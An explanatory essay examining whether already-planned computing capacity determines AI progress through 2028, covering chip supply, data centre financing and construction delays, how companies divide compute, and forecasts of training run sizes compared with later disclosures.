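# Does planned compute determine the next two years of AI progress?

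## What the claim says and what it assumes

Compute, short for computing power, is the largest single cost of developing a leading AI model. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI, commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts compute at about half of development costs, ahead of researchers' pay. Companies have to order the chips and construct the buildings long before they can train a model in them, so much of the compute they will have at the end of 2028 exists in December 2026 as orders, building sites and committed spending. Some forecasters conclude that this planned compute largely determines the next two years of AI progress, and that adding it up is enough to predict roughly how capable AI will be.

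That conclusion runs together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The supply claim is that orders, construction and spending commitments already determine how much compute AI companies will have through 2028. An analyst could check this by looking at factories, electricity and contracts, without knowing much about AI.

The forecasting claim is that we can predict how capable AI will be from this quantity of compute. Epoch AI defends a limited form of it. Once models have begun to make progress on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, more compute tends to raise their scores fairly predictably. While models still score no better than chance, it is hard to predict how much more compute they need to start improving. Epoch AI also says that we cannot use compute to predict when AI will match a skilled human at every cognitive task, only to identify a minimum set of things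 AI will probably be able to do.

The causal claim is that extra compute produces most of the improvement. If it is true, companies limited to today's compute until 2028 would miss most of the expected gains.

An invented example shows how the supply claim can be true while the other claims are false. Suppose a company will have ten times as much training compute in December 2028 as it has now, because it has paid for the chips and the building is under construction. Over the same two years, its researchers find training methods that reach any given level of ability with a thirtieth of the compute. Its best model in 2028 will then be as good as one that today's methods could produce with 300 times today's compute. A forecaster who counted the chips correctly but assumed unchanged methods would have expected a model equivalent to only ten times today's compute, and would be wrong by a factor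 of thirty. Compute would not have caused most of the gain either. Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms. Log 10 is 1 and log 30 is about 1.48, so compute gets roughly 40 per cent.

In 2024, AI progress may have sped up without faster growth in compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April of that year. Yet according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. The faster progress roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The evidence is not conclusive, because chips from the 2023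 surge went into service with some delay, and sales figures do not show how much of the compute went into training.

The forecasting claim can also be true without the causal one. If methods improved by the same factor every year, as regularly as chips arrived, a forecaster could extend both trends and predict capability correctly, even if compute accounted for less than half of the gain. Accurate compute-based forecasts are therefore weak evidence that compute caused the gain.

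### What companies use compute for

Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The most common figure in current debates is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Given "The capital of France is", for example, it learns to expect "Paris". In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. It might attempt a programming exercise many times and shift towards the attempts whose code passed the tests. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to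 solve science problems and write code, among other things, in this second stage. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model across both stages.

The same chips are also used for inference and research. Inference compute is what a trained model uses when it answers, so a reasoning model that works through several pages of algebra before replying uses more of it than a chatbot that replies at once. Research compute is what a company uses for experiments, such as training twenty small models on different mixtures of data to see which works best. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. Outsiders mostly cannot see how a company divides its chips among these uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development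 inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report this.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold each year, so a capability that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to reach one year would take about 10^25 the next. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A company that trains with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

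Effective compute is a convenient summary, but it assumes that a threefold gain in efficiency is worth exactly as much as three times the chips, for every task and model size. That is a strong assumption. Some efficiency gains help only with particular kinds of problem, and some shrink in larger models, so the figure becomes less reliable the further anyone extrapolates it.

### From money to capability

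The argument for the claim is that investors and companies commit money, which pays for data centres full of chips. Companies then use those data centres for larger training runs, which produce more capable models.

Each step in the chain rests on an assumption. Spending produces working data centres on schedule only if chip makers deliver and the sites get electricity. The data centres lead to larger training runs only if companies keep enough of their chips for training, when they also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. Larger runs lead to more capable models only if the past relation between compute and ability continues at sizes that nobody has tried. The conclusion can be uncertain even if each step is likely. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

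The steps are not independent, because the last one affects the first. Epoch AI argues that the capabilities it predicts would have great economic value, which gives investors a reason to keep paying for compute. But if new models disappointed, companies might stop paying for ever larger training runs and concentrate on serving existing models more cheaply. Epoch AI treats investment as the largest uncertainty in its compute forecast for this reason. This feedback has less time to change spending over two years than over five, since companies have already committed much of the money.

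Two factors lie outside the chain. One is better algorithms, which can raise capability with no additional money, data centres or FLOP. AI systems that speed up AI research would raise capability mainly through better algorithms, and Epoch AI names such systems as a key way progress could exceed its projections. The other factor is human decisions. A government can restrict training, and a company can hold back a training run for which it has the chips. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account by 机器之心, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) by at least six weeks. Counting chips would not have predicted this delay, which the company said it would spend on alignment research and on protecting its models from theft.

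### Why two years

Lead time is the delay between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it. For a large data centre it is roughly two years, so forecasts based on planned compute often look about that far ahead. Most of the capacity that will run in December 2028 is on order or under construction in December 2026. A company that decided today to double its capacity for 2028 would struggle to find the chips and power in time. In 2025, Epoch AI described the next generation of AI clusters, the large groups of connected chips on which companies train models, as "already priced in" and judged spending plans consistent with continued growth in compute until at least 2028. Companies have yet to place most of the orders for later years, so forecasters have to extend trends instead of counting projects.

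Even within the two years, companies can fall short of their planned compute much more easily than they can far exceed it. Construction can run late, a power connection can fall through, and a company short of cash can cancel an order. The plans for 2028 are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate, at least for the largest new sites.

Companies can change their methods faster than they can build data centres. Epoch AI cites reports that training runs for frontier models last around two months, so a company can train several generations of models, each with new techniques, while it waits for one data centre. It can also move existing chips between serving customers and training much faster than it can build a new data centre. Two years is a good horizon for testing the supply claim, but it does little to support the forecasting claim because methods have ample time to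 change.

### Who leans which way

Epoch AI puts more weight on compute. Its *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress" and argues that the most important new algorithms are general methods that let developers use more compute. It also cites some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of compute to find such algorithms, but calls this a key uncertainty. It accepts that capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the bottleneck. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts more weight on algorithms. According to 机器之心, he wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities over the past few years. He added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate themselves) and reinforcement learning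 take so much of it. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, guesses that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress.

These positions are closer than they sound, because Kaplan and Epoch AI are partly counting different things. Kaplan's remark about algorithms concerns the compute used to train a single model, while Epoch AI's case rests on compute more broadly, including whatever researchers need to discover better methods. Suppose a company runs thousands of experiments on its new chips and finds a technique that cuts the cost of training by two thirds. Someone who looks only at the final training run will credit the algorithm, while someone who looks at the whole company may credit the chips, since the researchers might not have found the technique without them. Tadepalli points out that researchers need compute to learn which of their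 ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running. How much of the gain belongs to compute depends on how many of those experiments the discovery needed.

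## From spending to working data centres

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases, equipment and energy. Alphabet alone accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). The total is a poor guide to how much compute will exist in 2028. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, so part of the rent is due decades from now. Some of the other $1.9 trillion pays for things unrelated to data centres, such as Amazon's content deals, and each company reports its commitments differently.

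Annual capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, is easier to tie to a date. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, spent $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which gives a figure of $777 billion for 2026. Analysts on average expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2028.

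Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Contracts for later years are larger still, as the title of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* indicates. Adding these sums to the hyperscalers' spending would count many of the same machines twice, because Anthropic's rent repays what Amazon or Google spent on the chips.

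### Raising the money

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres with the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the five companies had grown about 70 per cent a year since 2023, while cash from operations had grown only 23 per cent a year. At those rates, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. On the same trends, Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but Stanciuc reports that both already had negative free cash flow by October 2026, meaning that they were investing more than their operations brought in. All five companies were still profitable in Epoch AI's data, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its years of use. But to keep raising their spending they will need to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

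Anthropic had to borrow against future income much earlier. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. The chips will draw more than a gigawatt (GW) of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

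Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest part of the guaranteed debt, but asked for 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid last. A further $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centres, where Google guarantees part of the rent.

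Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading AI companies. The evidence is fairly strong for 2027, because investors agreed to much of this lending before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. It is weaker for later years. Broadcom and Google guarantee financing for chips they sell, so a collapse in demand would reduce their sales just as lenders called on the guarantees.

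### From chip orders to running machines

Investors put together much of Anthropic's financing within a few months, but the physical steps take longer. Most of the durations below are Epoch AI's estimates from 2025, and the installation time comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips.

| Step | Typical duration | What is still possible for December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips from existing production | About 6 months | Companies can order until spring 2028, if producers have chips to sell |
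| Upgrading an existing chip factory | About 2 years | Little, unless work is already under way |
| Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years | Too late to start |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | Builders can start during 2027 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | Mostly projects that have already started |
| Installing delivered chips | Weeks to 3 months | Companies can still speed this up |

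Some of these steps can overlap, since a company can order chips while builders are still working on the site. Factory expansion can't, because the new production line has to work before it can supply any chips. ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the critical equipment, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it, and the factory then needs time to install it and get a high share of usable chips from the line. A chip maker that decides on an upgrade in December 2026 will therefore add almost nothing to the compute running two years later.

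An AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor together. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this memory and packaging, rather than the processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. Adding memory and packaging lines also requires factory space and specialised equipment, so the two years for a factory upgrade are a reasonable first guess for how long it would take.

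A parts shortage limits the number of chips more than it limits compute, because each generation of chips is more powerful. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled over the same period, according to Epoch AI.

Construction times vary more than the table suggests. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data to put the time from the start of construction to operation at just over one year to about 3.6 years. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* describes how Meta took two to three years to build each of the first five buildings at its Prometheus site in Ohio, then used giant tents to put up the outer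 structures of five more within months. By early 2026 Prometheus was the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite monitoring of 138 projects, finds that build times have shortened by five months for projects that break ground.

Power supply is harder to speed up. According to the article on Neon Vagabond, a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years and a transmission line about ten, and the waiting list for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s. Epoch AI's figure of two to three years for a large power plant was at the low end of past experience, and given that waiting list, it looks optimistic for anyone who has not yet ordered a turbine. AllMind's *Almost half of data centers planned for 2026 in the US* reports that transformers, which bring grid electricity down to a voltage that a site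 can use, take up to five years to arrive, compared with two to two and a half years before 2020.

Developers try to get around the grid by generating their own electricity. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that projects relying wholly or partly on their own generators make up less than a tenth of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity. Many of these projects will need equipment from the same waiting lists. Developers can also use grid connections that somebody else already has. Anthropic's five data centres are split among several developers who brought sites with power and permits, so all five could be built in parallel. The supply of such sites is limited, and a large project that has no power arranged by December 2026 is unlikely to run at full size in 2028.

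Installation is quick by comparison. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered hardware working and earning money, and by the end of the year this was down to weeks. The delay still matters when sales are growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold chips with the computing power of 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at that point if chips take one quarter to enter service, or about 12 million if they take two.

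### What the growth rates imply for 2028

If the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be about six times as high in two years (2.5 × 2.5). The total stock of AI compute would grow by a similar factor, because under steady growth the total grows at the same rate as the additions. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

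Analysts' spending forecasts imply slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If hyperscaler spending rises 42 per cent in 2027 and 9 per cent in 2028, as analysts expect, the compute added each year would grow about 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2028. On recent trends, chips sold in 2026 make up about 60 per cent of the stock at the end of that year. Companies would add about 1.1 times that stock in 2027 and 1.6 times in 2028, bringing the total to about 3.7 times the end-2026 stock, well short of six times. However, analysts' recent forecasts have been too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that their average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

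A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's. A company that quadruples its compute every year will have 16 times as much after two years, and one that triples it will have nine times as much. Such growth is possible because each company starts with a small share and can rent chips that others would have used. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from its competitor xAI, which gave Anthropic about 300,000 H100-equivalents without anyone making a new chip.

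This cannot go on for long. If both companies quadrupled their compute every year, while the world's stock tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025, and then grew 2.5-fold a year, their joint share would be 20 to 27 per cent at the end of 2026 and 51 to 68 per cent at the end of 2028. Google, Meta, xAI, every Chinese developer and all other users would have to share the rest.

Sixteen times Anthropic's current spending is about $640 billion a year, and nine times OpenAI's is $450 billion. Together that is close to the $1.2 trillion that analysts expect the hyperscalers to invest in 2028. Rent is not directly comparable to capital spending, because it also pays for chips from earlier years, but the figures also suggest that both companies can keep up their growth through 2028 only if the hyperscalers invest far more than analysts expect. OpenAI itself forecasts slower growth. It expects its data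 centre capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, and compute would grow somewhat faster because newer chips do more with each watt.

The largest individual data centres have also grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since Colossus 1 opened in 2024. That estimate rests on only ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI varied the data to allow for measurement error, it got rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

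The record is now due to pause. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, also in Memphis, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Its list then has three bigger sites in quick succession:

- Goodnight, a Google DeepMind site, with 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027
- QTS Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million in November 2027
- Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028

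Epoch AI calls this a return to trend, although extending the 3.3-fold line to January 2028 gives about 5 million. Total compute can keep growing during the pause because other sites are catching up. Prometheus, Cedar Rapids and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were each due to reach about a million H100-equivalents in October or November 2026.

### Whether bigger projects take longer

Epoch AI argued in a 2025 analysis of lead times that growth in compute would soon slow. Nobody knows how much revenue a thousandfold increase in compute would bring in, so investors prefer to expand in steps and see the revenue from each step before deciding on the next. Each step also takes longer than the last. A company that needs a few thousand chips can rent them within days, but one that needs a few hundred thousand has to build a data centre, and an investment of $300 billion requires new chip factories.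 Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. It estimated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive only around 2035, instead of around 2030 as OpenAI's growth rate at the time implied.

On the simplest reading, each tenfold increase in capacity adds a year of delay, so a sixfold increase adds about 0.8 years. The compute expected in December 2028 on current trends would then arrive in autumn 2029.

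So far the leading companies have not slowed down. Epoch AI based its argument on OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year, and OpenAI has since tripled its annual spending. Investors also funded the next step before seeing results, lending Anthropic's partners several times Anthropic's annual revenue. SynMax's data suggest that construction, at least, has become faster. Epoch AI had named rapid construction as a reason its argument might be wrong, and thought the delay per tenfold increase might be only four months.

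Meta's Hyperion shows how uncertain such estimates are. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the full cluster in late 2029 or 2030. Its 2026 list projects that the site will set a world record in January 2028, about three years after the site's first entry in the list. The lead-time argument still applies to chip factories, where nobody has found a shortcut equivalent to Meta's tents. But factories not yet started will affect compute mainly after 2028.

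### Late sites and cancelled sites

Many data centres open late. Sightline Climate, a data company, found that 26 per cent of 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). For 2026 it counted at least 16 GW of planned capacity worldwide, with only 5 GW under construction. Sightline thought the other 11 GW could open on time only if work sped up dramatically, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). For 2027, CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites 21.5 GW announced and about 6.3 GW under construction. In July the energy intelligence firm Currence published nearly the same figures for 2026 as Sightline had five months earlier, as Patrizio reports. The two sets are so close that they probably share a source rather than independently confirm each other.

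The research firm SemiAnalysis rejects Sightline's count of 5 GW under construction worldwide. From satellite images, it concludes that the two largest hyperscalers alone are building more than that. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) lends this some support. The bank expects only 50 to 60 per cent of capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time. Even after allowing for those delays, it forecast 11.5 GW of new American capacity in the last nine months of 2026, on top of 2.2 GW in the first three, according to the American Public Power Association. That total of nearly 14 GW in one country is hard to reconcile with 5 GW under construction worldwide. Announcements are clearly unreliable, but Sightline's count is probably too low.

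Goldman's discount applies to forecasts that add up announced projects. A forecaster who extends the 2.5-fold trend in chip sales would count delays twice by applying it, because many sites also opened late in the years the trend covers. Data centre additions reached a record in 2025 despite the delays. Growth would fall below the trend only if delays got worse. If every site due by December 2028 were delayed by an extra six months, the increase over two years would be about fourfold instead of sixfold.

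Most of the problems in the news cause delays of this kind. A missing transformer, a shortage of electricians or a slow permit usually delays a project by months, and sometimes by more than a year. SoftwareSeni's *Why US AI Data Centre Delays and Cancellations Persist Despite Record Investment* describes a New Mexico campus for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, where permitting fights have pushed completion to 2029. For a forecast about 2028, that delay has the same effect as a cancellation. War can also cause delays. Josh You of Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but would probably not derail the buildout. Of the large projects on Epoch AI's list, the most exposed to such a crisis is OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates, which is due to reach 2 million H100-equivalents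 in January 2028.

Local opposition can stop projects altogether. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes growing resistance over water, electricity prices and quality of life. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a site, has banned future data centres, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. SoftwareSeni reports that in July 2026 New York froze new permits for data centres above 50 megawatts. Such bans mostly affect sites where construction has not started, so they matter more for 2029 and 2030 than for 2028. SoftwareSeni also reports that much of the capacity counted as cancelled never had a site or a power supply.

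When a company drops out of a project, the compute often goes to someone else. OpenAI withdrew from the planned expansion at Abilene, and Epoch AI's list now shows Microsoft as the user, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents due in November 2027. Anthropic's lenders have prepared for the possibility that Anthropic stops paying for its TPUs. Broadcom could then take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. In both cases, a forecast of the original company's compute would be wrong, but a forecast of the world total would still hold.

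Large-scale cancellations would require buyers across the industry to stop ordering chips, most plausibly because AI revenue had fallen short. Stanciuc cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off. So far revenue has kept up. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The two companies now spend roughly $90 billion a year on compute. At current growth rates, that would reach about $1.1 trillion a year in two years, and revenue would have to more than triple each year to keep pace. Revenue grew that fast in 2024 and 2025, starting from a few billion dollars. If it only doubled each year, it would reach about $420 billion in August 2028, and either investors would have to cover a gap of more than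 $600 billion a year or the companies would have to order less. Chips already installed would keep running, so the cuts would fall first on orders for late 2028 and beyond.

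## From data centres to training runs

Once a company has its chips, a short formula gives the largest training run it could carry out on them:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × duration

A four-month training run on 100,000 Nvidia H100s would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Each chip has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, but the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so this estimate assumes they average 40 per cent of top speed. Four months is about 10.4 million seconds, so the total is 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 10.4 million. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost a little under $600 million.

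A chip's top speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. H100s work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so at the lower precision the same chips could do 8 × 10^26 operations in those four months. Forecasters use both formats, and a comparison that ignores the difference can be wrong by a factor of two.

How much of a chip's top speed a company uses depends on the kind of training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on H800s (a variant of the H100 with slower memory and connections) and no more than 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes out its attempts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. At 10 per cent of top speed, the 100,000 H100s would perform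 only 10^26 FLOP in four months. So if a company moves chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its FLOP count can fall even though it keeps just as many chips busy.

Estimates of how long large training runs last range from about two to five months, so duration varies less than the number of chips used. That number depends on what else the company wants to do with its chips.

### How companies divide their chips

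The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports on documents shown to investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost that it spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which means OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it divides its spending between training and research, so Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion for research and development. With inference, the total is about $7 billion.

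Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI had paid for the final training of the models it released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and a price of $2 per chip per hour, all near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, the run would have cost about $370 million. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, it would have used about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

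The final runs cost about $500 million in all, or a tenth of research and development compute and 7 per cent of the total. The rest of the research and development budget went on experiments, synthetic data, trial runs and models that OpenAI never released. The totals are approximate, because the investor papers date from September 2024 and include projections for the last months of the year, but they would have to be very far off for final training to be the largest item.

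Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to disclose their research and development compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took about 23 per cent of spending on that compute at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between jobs, so final runs' share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher.

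AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, has the leading company using about 20 per cent of its compute for training runs and 35 per cent for experiments. Although the training share is small, training runs would still get more than 20 times as much compute as in 2024.

The world's stock of chips is an even poorer guide to the size of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems at Google and Meta, served cloud customers or belonged to smaller AI developers. If all three companies spent 7 per cent of their compute on final training, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs used about 1 to 2 per cent of the world total. Companies could therefore make their runs ten times as large without anyone building a data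 centre, or keep them the same size as the world's stock grew.

Estimates for individual companies vary in quality. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Its estimate for Anthropic, 1 million or more, is based partly on an internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW.

Since then, users have competed harder for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, while its coding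 assistant Codex reached four million weekly developers.

Chip counts understate how fast supply has grown, though. In November Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. If that continues, companies can serve more users with each chip and may be able to move some chips to training.

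### A forecast for 2026

In December 2024, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, forecast the size of future training runs from the data centres that companies were building. Google, for example, had two groups of neighbouring sites that would each reach about 1 GW by the end of 2025. A gigawatt can power about 500,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Running at 40 per cent of top speed for four months, they would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. He thought the models then in use had taken between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train.

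Nesov expected systems of this size to start producing models in 2026, using about 250 times the training compute of the original GPT-4. He also expected the success of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, announced that month, to help justify building systems five times as large, which could be ready by 2028.

The companies did get the power. OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than a gigawatt at the end of 2025, though not necessarily in a single training system. But the only figure for training compute that a leading company has disclosed for 2026 is a fiftieth of what Nesov had forecast. Kaplan gave a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. A million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could do that much computation in three days.

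backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and notes a later clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. So the low number cannot be the result of leaving out the second stage of training.

Kaplan's statement covers most of Anthropic's models but doesn't specifically address its largest ones. Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models, could still have used more than 10^26. He revised his guesses the day after the disclosure.

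| Model or run | Training compute (FLOP) | Number format | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest models of 2026 | 5 × 10^27 | 16-bit | Nesov's forecast, December 2024 |
| Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8-bit | Nesov's estimate, earlier in 2026 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 | Not stated | Disclosed by Kaplan, December 2026 |
| Fable 5.0 | About 3 × 10^26 | 16-bit | Nesov's guess after the disclosure |
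| Anthropic's next large run, expected in January 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 8-bit | Nesov's estimate, earlier in 2026 |
| The same run | About 1.5 × 10^27 | 16-bit | Nesov's guess after the disclosure |

Nesov cut his figures for Anthropic's largest 2026 models and for the January run by about a factor of four each. A factor of two in each cut is a change of units, because he had assumed that Anthropic trained in 8-bit numbers and now thinks it used 16-bit ones, which would halve the number of operations the same chips perform. The other factor of two is a real reduction in the size of the run.

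If he is right about Fable 5.0, the forecast of December 2024 was about 17 times too high for Anthropic. It may have been closer for OpenAI and Google, which had at least as much compute as Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI says it has had little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025, so a run of several times 10^27 FLOP could have taken place without outsiders knowing. Still, Nesov's own estimate for the largest models had already fallen well below 5 × 10^27 FLOP before Anthropic disclosed anything. He had previously assumed that a company would use a whole gigawatt to pretrain one model, but had lowered that to 300 MW, out of a total of 1 to 2 GW.

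GPT-4.5 may be a better comparison. OpenAI trained it in 2024 with about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's 2026 flagship used about the same amount. Yet in 2025 alone, OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster.

### Why the runs stayed small

Large models are expensive to serve because a company pays for a model's size with every token the model produces, whereas it pays for training only once. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used models' speeds and prices to estimate their undisclosed sizes, measured in parameters, the values that training adjusts. The original GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o was faster and cost $10, so Erdil inferred that it had only about 200 billion.

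A smaller model can take as much compute to train as a larger one if it is trained on much more text, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on much more text, and therefore with far more compute, than the Llama 2 model of the same size.

In distillation, a company trains a large model and then uses its output to train a smaller one, which becomes more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly on output from Mythos 5. If so, a FLOP count for Opus 4.8 alone could leave out much of the compute behind its capabilities.

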